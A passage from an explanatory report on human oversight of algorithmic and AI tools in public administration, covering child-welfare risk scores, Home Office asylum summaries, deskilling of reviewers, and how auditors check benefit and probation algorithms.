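An experienced officer also has a much better claim to correct a system on facts about the past than on a forecast of who will commit fraud next year. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people can easily tell when a program has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which children will come to harm. The fault in Allegheny concerned what had already happened to a family, which a screener could look up. The cleaner's late wages are also a fact about the past.

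### Caseworkers who kept their own view

Staff can also fail by ignoring a useful score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. These teams discussed the case and reached a view before looking at the score.

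When a very high or very low score matched the caseworkers' view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. The researchers found no instance of a caseworker questioning a score they agreed with. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one called "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a reason why the tool was wrong. One caseworker said of the scores, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

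Only two decisions changed, both towards more scrutiny. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they reconsidered some cuts that nobody could explain with certainty. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family.

Some of the caseworkers' criticisms were well founded. The tool used 460 pieces of information but did not use the current report, so its scores could not reflect a recent divorce, a new step-parent or a child's injury. Caseworkers also knew which kinds of informant to trust and which families already had a social worker. Other criticisms were wrong. Several caseworkers attributed high scores to the parents' criminal records, which this tool did not use. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

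Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and take this as further evidence that the scores did not sway the caseworkers. But the finding may be more troubling than that, because if the scores and the decisions both tracked the same danger well, they should have tended to agree even without any influence. They may have differed because the tool predicted foster care within two years, while the caseworkers had to decide whether a particular allegation justified an investigation. The study covered 207 reports from one county and had no data on what later happened to the children, so it cannot show whether the tool or the caseworkers were right.

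The result is almost the reverse of automation bias. It is closer to the behavior of the police officers who trusted recommendations that matched their professional judgment. A team like this would probably resist good tools as well as faulty ones.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Public offices have also begun using tools built on language models, which summarise evidence instead of scoring it. The UK's Home Office has tested two. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other finds and summarises official information about asylum seekers' home countries. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the first saved 23 minutes per case, or 32% of the time officials spent reviewing transcripts, and the second saved 37 minutes per case.

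The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. But technical specialists had checked every interview summary before officials saw it, and had removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot therefore cannot show whether officials would have caught the bad summaries themselves, as they would need to if no specialists checked them first.

The time figures imply that officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool and 49 with it, so they evidently did not rely on the summary alone. But officials can only find an omission by reading the passage that the summary left out, and the tool saves time by reducing that reading. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Officials who doubted a sentence had to search for its source, and some said they saved little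 time as a result. The search tool did provide references, but officials still had to open the full country document.

Among users of the interview summaries, 23% were not fully confident in the information. None of the users interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decisions, but the earlier experiments give little reason to trust such self-reports. Only 26 of 60 users answered the first survey, and the Home Office set aside a second because it had just six responses.

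The social worker who noticed that Copilot's summary of an assessment was completely wrong did what the Home Office expects of its officials. Subtler mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a man says on page 12 of an interview transcript that the police arrested him, and on page 41 that they came back for his brother. A summary that mentioned only the arrest would look complete. An official who had conducted the interview might remember the brother, but one who had taken over the case would have to read to page 41 to learn about him.

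Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that opposes the tools, reports in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that the search tool is already available to all asylum decision-makers. In an April 2026 answer, a Home Office minister repeated that officials cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Lawyers concluded in a March 2026 opinion that the use of both tools may breach duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality, according to the immigration law site EIN. No court has confirmed their view.

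Outsiders have had trouble checking the Home Office's findings. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold information a member of the public had requested about the evaluation. In the same month, Open Rights Group (2026) called for findings to be published and independently reviewed, and for comprehensive guidance for caseworkers.

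### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, thinks that policies requiring human oversight take the wrong approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official can override the machine, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

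Green first argues from the experimental evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and introduce their own biases, and neither explanations nor a formal right to override solves this.

His second claim is that when governments require oversight anyway, the promise that a person will check each decision makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. An agency can then adopt a system that it could not otherwise justify. When the tool fails, the official who approved the output takes the blame, although the agency chose the tool and the vendor built it. In the housing office, the officer who confirmed the cleaner's score would be blamed, even if she had five minutes per claim and no access to the payslips.

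Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Allegheny is a partial counterexample to Green's first claim, because staff there corrected many scores that were too low without knowing that anything was wrong. But they were much worse at correcting scores that were too high, so a county would have been wrong to rely on them to protect families from needless investigations. Green's test would reveal that difference. Under the same test, the Home Office would have had to show officials some faulty summaries, perhaps from closed claims, and count how many they caught.

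Public approval is less certain to help. The Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet without any mention of income averaging, and a public review would have been no better informed if the department had left out the same fact. Evidence gathered before adoption also goes out of date as staff leave and the tool changes. But Green is right that an agency should have to show that its reviewers can find errors, instead of assuming they can because they are human.

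### When expertise helps

The Allegheny screeners had information that did not come through the tool. They spoke to the person making the report and could open the same databases the tool had misread. They also had time, since a call and its paperwork took 25 to 35 minutes on average. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on automated advice.

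Spotting an error achieves little if the official lacks the authority to act on it. In Allegheny, a screener who disagreed with a mandatory flag had to persuade a supervisor, and supervisors often agreed. In Douglas County, one team feared that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". That fear gives staff a reason to follow the tool even when they think it is wrong.

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners in Allegheny County did not learn what happened to families, whether or not they had recommended an investigation. A screener could therefore handle thousands of referrals without finding out which of her judgments had been right. This may be why senior staff were no better than newcomers at correcting the scores. The county could pass investigators' findings back to screeners quite cheaply, but it would have much less to tell them about the families that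 nobody visited, and those are the cases in which a screener may have missed a child in danger.

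## How automation weakens the knowledge needed to check it

The screeners in Allegheny County could correct the tool's scores partly because they still answered the calls and opened the files themselves. When an office automates most of its decisions, staff lose this daily practice, and their skills can decline as a result. This deskilling threatens verification capacity, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) defines as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated aid.

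The housing office could lose this ability gradually, without taking any step that looks like a decision to stop checking claims. At first the system handles only simple claims, and officers see fewer payslips. Two years later, an officer who used to apply the rule on late wages every week either has to look it up or has forgotten that it exists. The office needs fewer officers, so it stops taking on trainees. When the government amends the rule, a manager passes the change to the vendor, and only the vendor's programmers know how the system applies it. Then the last experienced officer retires and nobody replaces her.

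### Operators who only watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation erodes operators' skills in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automated the work because they thought operators unreliable, but kept them for tasks that could not be automated, such as taking over when the system failed. Operators need more skill than normal during a failure because it usually calls for unusual actions, but they have become less skilled after months of watching a screen.

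Bainbridge argues that people recall what they use often, and gives the example of a school subject they passed an exam in but have not thought about since. She adds that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so people who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. Some of her contemporaries worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An agency that has just automated is in the same position because its first reviewers learned the job by doing it, so early results of human oversight may be better than later ones.

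Automated systems are also hard to monitor. According to research Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough, the person monitoring it has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

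Some of this applies less to a benefits office, because a housing officer can spend an hour looking up the law, whereas a plant operator may have seconds to act. But a wrongful refusal doesn't set off an alarm, as a failing plant usually does, so an officer who has forgotten that late wages need special treatment has no reason to look up the rule.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the later stages of this process in two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Whenever it automated a step, it had to standardise the earlier ones, which left officials less and less room for judgment. By the early 1980s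 they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

After a new law in 1986, the agency's successor employed form processors, who typed applications into the computer, which decided them. Only the objections and appeals department kept a few officials who assessed individual cases. From the mid-1990s, students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the form processors began to disappear too.

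Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, police officers, prosecutors and judges could each consider the circumstances of an offence. The Netherlands then moved traffic offences into administrative law and gave the fines to a central collection agency, whose staff enter data, verify addresses and handle problem payments. None of this takes legal expertise. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a driver showed that a traffic sign was missing. The new law did not allow this, and the agency had no way to do it. Much of the expertise disappeared because the law no longer required it.

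Somebody still has to decide what a statute's vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who exercise it once, for everybody, when they write the software. The designers of the student grants system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way an administrative court later rejected. An official who misread those rules would have affected only her own applicants.

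Some of what officials "knew" before automation was prejudice, and applicants were better off without it. Officials gave women smaller grants because women could supposedly sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them.

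*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a follow-up study, found that automation had gone further. In 2014 computers made 77% of initial decisions on Dutch child benefit. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people submitted each year. In both systems the decision rules were "virtually untraceable". Programmers had added to the software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. If an agency withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, staff sometimes could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

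In these systems, nobody could set out the full rules any more, so the knowledge did not simply move from caseworkers to developers. A post-hoc method could still estimate which inputs influenced an output, but somebody would have to reconstruct the rules before anyone could compare them with the statute.

Staff at these agencies also see only the cases that the system cannot decide or flags as suspicious. A child benefit official may become an expert on births abroad and never look at an ordinary claim, although a coding error in ordinary claims could affect thousands of families. Trainees lose the simple cases they would otherwise learn from. Bainbridge similarly argued that automating the easy parts of a job in industrial plants can make the difficult parts harder.

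### Gan and Gan's model

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, show how an organisation could lose its verification capacity even while it manages its costs sensibly. In their model, people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. Each contributes evidence, and the chance of catching an error depends on the total. With the settings Gan and Gan chose, it is

$$\text{detection}=\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25+K+C}-1.645\right)$$

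K is the staff's trained expertise, C is the evidence from the checker, and 0.25 is what people without special training contribute. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, since staff could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything. When the checker fails, C is zero.

Expertise fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. Practice is expensive because staff doing the work by hand are slower than the system. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to fund by minimising its total cost, which includes the harm from errors it misses. Gan and Gan simulated this choice for three checkers, each after a long period without a failure.

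| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Expertise (K) | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker catches almost all errors while the checker works. When it fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no special training would catch. They start to rebuild their expertise at once, so most of the gap closes within ten of the model's time periods.

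The formula shows why practice stops. While the best checker is working, raising expertise from 0.48 to 5.12 would lift detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%. With the weakest checker, the same increase would lift it from 53% to 87%. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore sees almost no benefit from paying for expertise until the checker fails, when the same increase would lift detection from 21.5% to 75%.

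The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from its errors, but it still saves money by giving up practice. Over a long run that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. The best checker gives worse results only during failures, when the organisation misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% with the weakest. Most people are better off with the best checker, but those whose cases come up when it fails are worse off.

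Gan and Gan also simulated an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm its errors cause. With the intermediate checker, its expertise falls from 2.46 to 0.57, and when the checker fails, it detects 23% of errors instead of 50%. By the formula, its detection on ordinary days would drop only from 91% to about 84%, so routine performance figures would understate how much expertise it had lost.

This matters for benefits agencies because a wrongful refusal mainly harms the claimant. The hospital cleaner loses her help with the rent, while the housing office saves the money unless she appeals. A wrongful payment costs the office directly. If the model is roughly right, an agency that watches its budget will tend to keep the expertise needed to find overpayments and lose the expertise needed to find wrongful refusals. Appeals, compensation and bad publicity can shift some of the harm back to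 the agency, as happened with Robodebt in Australia, but often years later. Making the agency pay for all its errors would reduce the problem but not solve it, because the organisations in the table already pay for all of theirs and still lose expertise.

The recovery in the last column depends on somebody noticing the failure. For claims like the cleaner's, the system runs normally but has never covered the rule on late wages, so it never helps detect that error. Nobody starts retraining because nobody knows that anything is wrong, and detection of such errors could stay low indefinitely.

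The model also assumes that human and automated evidence can substitute for each other. Some tools need expert interpretation, and improving them could make expertise more valuable. An organisation can also compensate by accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. A housing office would then have to reopen one in five correct decisions, which takes staff it may no longer have.

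### Evidence from doctors, pilots and accountants

Gan and Gan consider a colonoscopy study to be the closest clinical evidence. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After its introduction, the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

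Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

Budzyń and colleagues are cautious about what caused the fall because they did not assign doctors at random to work with or without exposure to AI. Other changes could have played a part. The total number of examinations almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the type that matters most for cancer,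 hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when working without it. If so, they had come to depend on the AI but still knew how to recognise an adenoma. A missed adenoma is just as harmful to the patient in either case, but an employer can restore attention much faster than lost knowledge.

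Gan and Gan summarise research on pilots that separates skill from experience more clearly. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of performance on a manual precision approach than total flying experience. An agency should therefore be wary of using years of service as evidence that its reviewers can still decide a claim unaided. An officer can keep adding years of service without having worked through a claim since the system arrived.

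The study closest to benefits work concerns an accounting firm. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm. The firm's accountants had spent seven years using software that calculated how cars, buildings and machinery lost value and produced the tax reports. The country's accounting and tax rules treat these losses differently, and mismatches can build up for years, so the work depends heavily on practical experience. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and even three experienced accountants struggled.

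The software had a function that displayed the logic of its calculations, and the vendor told users about changes in the law and the reasons for them. The firm also made one accountant responsible for attending training and passing on what they learned. But the software worked so well that checking it seemed unnecessary. One accountant recalled looking at the results at "an approximate level only, and mainly just trusting that they will be correct". Another said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

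Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who rely on the software become complacent and pay less attention, so their skills fade and they rely on it more. The accountants eventually relearned the work by doing it. One found checking tax figures in a spreadsheet painstaking, but said it made the whole process clearer.

The study covers only one firm and did not test the accountants' skills before the software arrived, so it relies on what they remembered. It still gives reason to doubt that explanations will prevent deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI as a possible remedy, but this firm's accountants had explanations and fell out of practice anyway. The firm noticed the loss only because it withdrew the software. If it had kept the software and the vendor had misread a new tax rule, the accountants would have been ill-equipped to notice the error.

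Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the concern to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that prolonged use erodes the skills needed for oversight, and that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire them. Their position paper does not report a new experiment.

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of how AI agents could go wrong at work. Loss of skills and of the ability to oversee the agent made up 21.3% of the scenarios, mostly where the agent assisted a worker instead of replacing one. Workers who reviewed a sample found the scenarios plausible, but the percentage does not measure how often such losses happen.

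### Home-care cuts and empty posts

In public agencies, there is more evidence that knowledge disappears because people lose the work or leave than that skills fade in those who stay. In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses' judgment about how many hours of home care disabled people could receive through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho also used an algorithm. According to a report by the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, both states drastically cut people's care without explaining the cuts. The people affected sued, and the courts ultimately ruled both programmes illegal.

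When the state suddenly cuts the care hours of a woman whose disability has not changed, she can tell that something is wrong, and so could a nurse who knows her. Tracing the cut to a particular rule in the software is much harder. Idaho developed its software in-house and at first refused to explain it, calling it a trade secret. In Arkansas, an outside nonprofit built the algorithm, but the state had to defend it in court. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the plaintiffs in both cases still had "very little understanding" of how and why the systems had reduced their benefits.

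Arkansas stopped using nurses' judgment to set people's hours of care, and so lost that judgment faster than if the nurses' skills had faded. The case does not show that the nurses forgot how to assess people. After the change, only people who understood the algorithm could fully explain anyone's hours.

The Roosevelt Institute, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, describes how Indiana replaced interviews by career caseworkers with online forms and a call centre for people applying for Medicaid and food assistance. The new employees were too inexperienced to handle the complicated calls they received, and could not keep up with indexing millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left, so the state lost people who knew how to repair the automated system's errors.

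Agencies also lose staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The Roosevelt Institute reports that US state and local governments laid off more than 700,000 employees at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and that another 150,000 retired early. Hiring recovered, and governments at all levels added 360,000 jobs in 2023, not counting education and the postal service. But in November of that year, state and local governments had twice as many openings as hires. Workers who assess eligibility for benefits were in one of the groups with the highest vacancy rates. The number of applicants for government jobs had halved between 2021 and 2022.

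The federal government then began to shrink its workforce. By an early count in 2025, 23,000 workers had taken buyouts, resigned or lost their jobs, while hiring was frozen and agencies were announcing "AI-first" strategies. Neither this figure nor the vacancy figures show how many of the missing staff could check a benefit decision. Recruits who fill the vacancies need years to acquire the knowledge of colleagues who retired early.

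Empty posts also encourage automation. Idaho's head of human resources said the state was looking for ways to provide services, including enrolment in state benefits, with fewer people. An understaffed office has an understandable reason to automate routine claims, but new officers would have learned from those claims. If the office later wants to check the system, it may have no experienced reviewers and no one who can train new ones.

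### When losing a skill does little harm

Some skills can lapse safely. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of cursive writing, which typing has largely replaced, and point out that maintaining obsolete skills takes time away from useful ones. The accounting manager at the firm they studied still found the automation software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard (Rinta-Kahila, 2024).

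A skill is safe to lose if someone could still find the errors without it. Housing officers no longer need to add up wages by hand, because anybody can check a sum with a calculator. But if nobody in the office knows that wages paid late belong to earlier months, checking the sum will only reproduce the wrong total. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another reliable check or can safely delay its decisions. A benefits office can rarely delay safely, because claimants still have to pay rent.

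People may also learn from AI. Nevada is developing a tool that summarises the evidence in unemployment appeals and recommends a decision, which a government worker can approve or override. According to the Roosevelt Institute, one official called it "somewhat of a training tool as well" because it finds laws that staff may not have known about. A nonprofit in Los Angeles built a chatbot that answers case managers' questions about benefit rules and links to the original sources. If the housing office had such a tool, a new officer might learn the rule on late wages years before an older colleague mentioned it.

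Gan and Gan cite an experiment in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help, and how much they learned varied with how they used the AI. In medicine, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results for specific skills than traditional clinical training. An agency could therefore automate decisions on most claims and still train people to make them.

However, a reviewer who learns the law mainly from Nevada's tool will know the provisions it retrieves but may not know those it misses. That knowledge would not help her notice when the tool omits a provision. Links to the original sources help only if she reads beyond the linked passage, and reviewers with a large backlog, such as Nevada's 40,000 appeals, are under pressure to move on.

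The most serious objection is that none of these studies directly measured deskilling among officials. Bovens and Zouridis documented changes in jobs and organisations but did not test what the remaining staff could do. The Roosevelt Institute collected cases from news reports, research and private conversations, and chose many of them to illustrate problems. Colonoscopy and flying depend partly on perception and physical control, which matter much less in deciding a benefit claim.

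Junior child protection screeners in Allegheny County, however, corrected scores that were too low about as well as senior staff did. Newcomers may therefore be able to learn to check a system while using it, as long as they keep handling the cases themselves. The result does not show how well they would do in an office where the system handles nearly all the cases and the senior staff have left.

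Gan and Gan propose tests that an agency could use to measure this loss of knowledge. The agency would learn most by testing its staff before the system takes over their work, because later it may have nobody left who can say what a competent officer would have noticed.

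## Auditing a system when the right answer is uncertain

An official who reviews a claim can correct that one decision, while auditors examine many closed claims to find out how often a system is wrong and whose claims it gets wrong. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, typically against standards set in advance. But according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, there is no settled understanding of an "algorithmic audit", and when a law requires one, the term may mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by outsiders.

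An audit of the decisions themselves has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of cases.
2. Establish the correct decision for each.
3. Compare it with the decision the office made.
4. Look for patterns in the differences, such as errors that mostly affect one group.

Statisticians and programmers can do most of this auditing. They know, for example, that the sample has to include refusals, because a sample of claims in payment would leave out the hospital cleaner. They can also test the system itself. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes 56 criteria for formal audits, grouped under data, model, code and system, and a technical auditor can check many of them without knowing any housing law.

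In the second step, a reviewer has to establish the correct decision by asking for the cleaner's payslips and deciding her claim afresh, preferably without seeing the office's answer. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule on late wages will refuse the claim again, and the audit will count that refusal as correct.

Experts may also disagree, as when two experienced officials read the same asylum interview and differ on whether the applicant is credible. The auditors could ask both to decide separately and count an error only when neither would defend the original decision. This convention is reasonable, but it gives a lower error rate than counting every disagreement, so audits that use different conventions are not comparable.

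### When weaker reviewers make a system look better

Suppose an office got 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and reviewers who re-decide them all mistakenly flag 5% of the 900 sound decisions. Practised reviewers catch 75% of the errors, the rate that Gan and Gan's simulation gave for staff with the weakest automated checker when it first fails. Unpractised reviewers catch 21.5%, the rate for staff with the best checker when it first fails.

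| | Practised reviewers | Unpractised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 75 | 21.5 |
| Sound decisions wrongly flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 120 | about 67 |
| Share of flagged decisions that are really wrong | 62.5% | 32% |

The system looks almost twice as good in the second column because its auditors are worse. If an office used practised reviewers before it automated and unpractised ones five years later, it could report that errors had nearly halved when the true number had not changed. Even if the true number had doubled to 200, the unpractised reviewers would flag only 83 decisions.

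The auditors can correct for this. The flagged rate is made up of the errors the reviewers catch and the sound decisions they flag by mistake:

$$\text{flagged rate}=\text{detection rate}\times\text{true rate}+\text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-\text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true error rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

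The formula gives a true error rate of 10% for both groups: (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) for the practised reviewers and (0.0665 − 0.05) / (0.215 − 0.05) for the unpractised ones. But it needs the reviewers' own detection rate, which the audit results do not show. If the unpractised reviewers believe they still catch 75% of errors, they will calculate a true rate of 2.4%.

To measure their detection rate, reviewers need cases with known answers. Estimating a 75% detection rate to within about five percentage points takes about 290 known errors. If one decision in ten is wrong, the office's best experts would have to decide almost 2,900 real claims to find that many. Planting errors in test files takes less work, but an expert still has to write them.

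Knowing the detection rate does not fully make up for weak reviewers either. If the 1,000 claims are a random sample of a much larger number, the practised reviewers' estimate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 percentage points from chance alone. The unpractised reviewers' margin is about 9 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

The correction fails completely when nobody on the team can recognise an error. Reviewers who do not know the rule on late wages will flag claims like the cleaner's no more often than sound ones. Their detection rate for that error then equals their false-alarm rate, which makes the denominator zero, so the audit provides no information about how common the error is.

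Real figures can be ambiguous in the same way. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a programme in which the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews existing benefit claims. In 2024-25 the reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed, when the department had expected 24%. These percentages alone don't show whether there were fewer errors than expected or the reviewers missed more of them.

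### What national audit offices check

National audit offices examine public spending and report to parliament. They have long given opinions on whether benefit payments follow the law, regardless of whether people or automated systems decided them. In the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26*, its head again qualified the opinion on the department's spending because of fraud and error in benefits. By 2025, successive heads had done so for 37 years.

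Their audits of algorithms, however, mostly check whether an agency has the right safeguards. The Netherlands Court of Audit began early, reporting in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that it could analyse the algorithms it examined and that they "were not black boxes". For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it tested nine systems against a list of basic requirements, and three met them all.

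Many of the failures were mundane. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check a crime-forecasting system for bias. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm for assessing passport photographs, and could not itself verify that the results were correct.

In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe how they and their colleagues at the Court audit these systems. The auditors read the agency's documents, interview its staff and rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then classify the remaining risk as low, medium or high and decide whether the system complies. The teams combine specialists in governance, privacy, data and IT because, as their project lead put it, "Not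 one of the domains has the whole picture."

This kind of audit can reveal that an agency has no way to check its own decisions, as with the passport photographs, but it does not involve deciding the cases again. One of the nine algorithms pays housing benefit claims that clearly meet the conditions and passes the rest to an official. The Court criticised its IT controls, but an agency could fix those controls completely and still have a program that fails to account for late wages.

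The audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a white paper with an audit catalogue, in 2020 and updated it in 2023, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* acknowledges that British auditors were not coming across many machine learning models in government decisions at the time. Brazil has since joined the five offices for a new catalogue, the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, with checklists that cover everything from governance and data quality to the monitoring of systems in live use. An auditor can use such a checklist to ask whether an agency tested its system before launch, but the agency's own experts have to supply the correct answers for that test.

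In the largest recent exercise, EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 audit offices compared how well prepared their governments were for AI, using more than 92 questions on matters such as strategy, budgets and staff. Governments often measured the success of AI projects by efficiency and did not consistently evaluate the projects. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. More AI experts would help with three of the four audit steps, but the second also requires people who know benefits or asylum law.

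### A public formula and the wrong software

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security recently showed how much technical auditors can find when the right answer is written down. Dutch probation services, which advise courts on suspects and offenders, use an algorithm called OXREC to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. OXREC is a fairly simple model with 13 inputs, such as age, sex and drug use, and its formula is public.

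For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the inspectorate compared the published formula with the program code. The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison. It also used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the weight for drug abuse when predicting general reoffending. Both mistakes dated from 2018.

The inspectorate simulated the effect of these and other defects. About 21% of cases fell into the wrong risk category for general reoffending (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high), and about 6% did for violent reoffending. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports about 44,000 cases a year. If the simulated rate held for all cases, more than 9,000 people a year got the wrong category for general reoffending.

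Finding the swapped formulas took no knowledge of criminology, because the published formula served as the standard. But publishing the formula had not exposed the mistake in seven years, because the error was in the software and no one could find it by studying the formula alone.

Other defects were harder to see from the numbers. The developers trained OXREC on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the Dutch services defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch services also counted volunteering and looking after children. Staff could not enter a severe mental illness, so the program treated everyone as having none. A probation officer who had interviewed a man with psychosis could have known that his score was too low, but only if she knew what went into it. The inspectorate found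 that staff training did not explain this well enough. An internal podcast told staff that without OXREC their judgment was no better than tossing a coin.

The probation services stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026 and plan to bring it back once they have corrected it. In its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) states that nobody can now establish whether the wrong categories changed the advice to courts, because a human judgment cannot be reconstructed. This is probably true of individual cases. Auditors could still give the same old files to two groups of probation officers, one with the original scores and one with corrected scores, and compare their advice. That would show how much the score affects advice on average, though not which defendants were affected.

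### Registers of algorithms

Auditors can only examine systems they know about, and several governments have set up public registers for this reason. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the national register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks, and the Court found that they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

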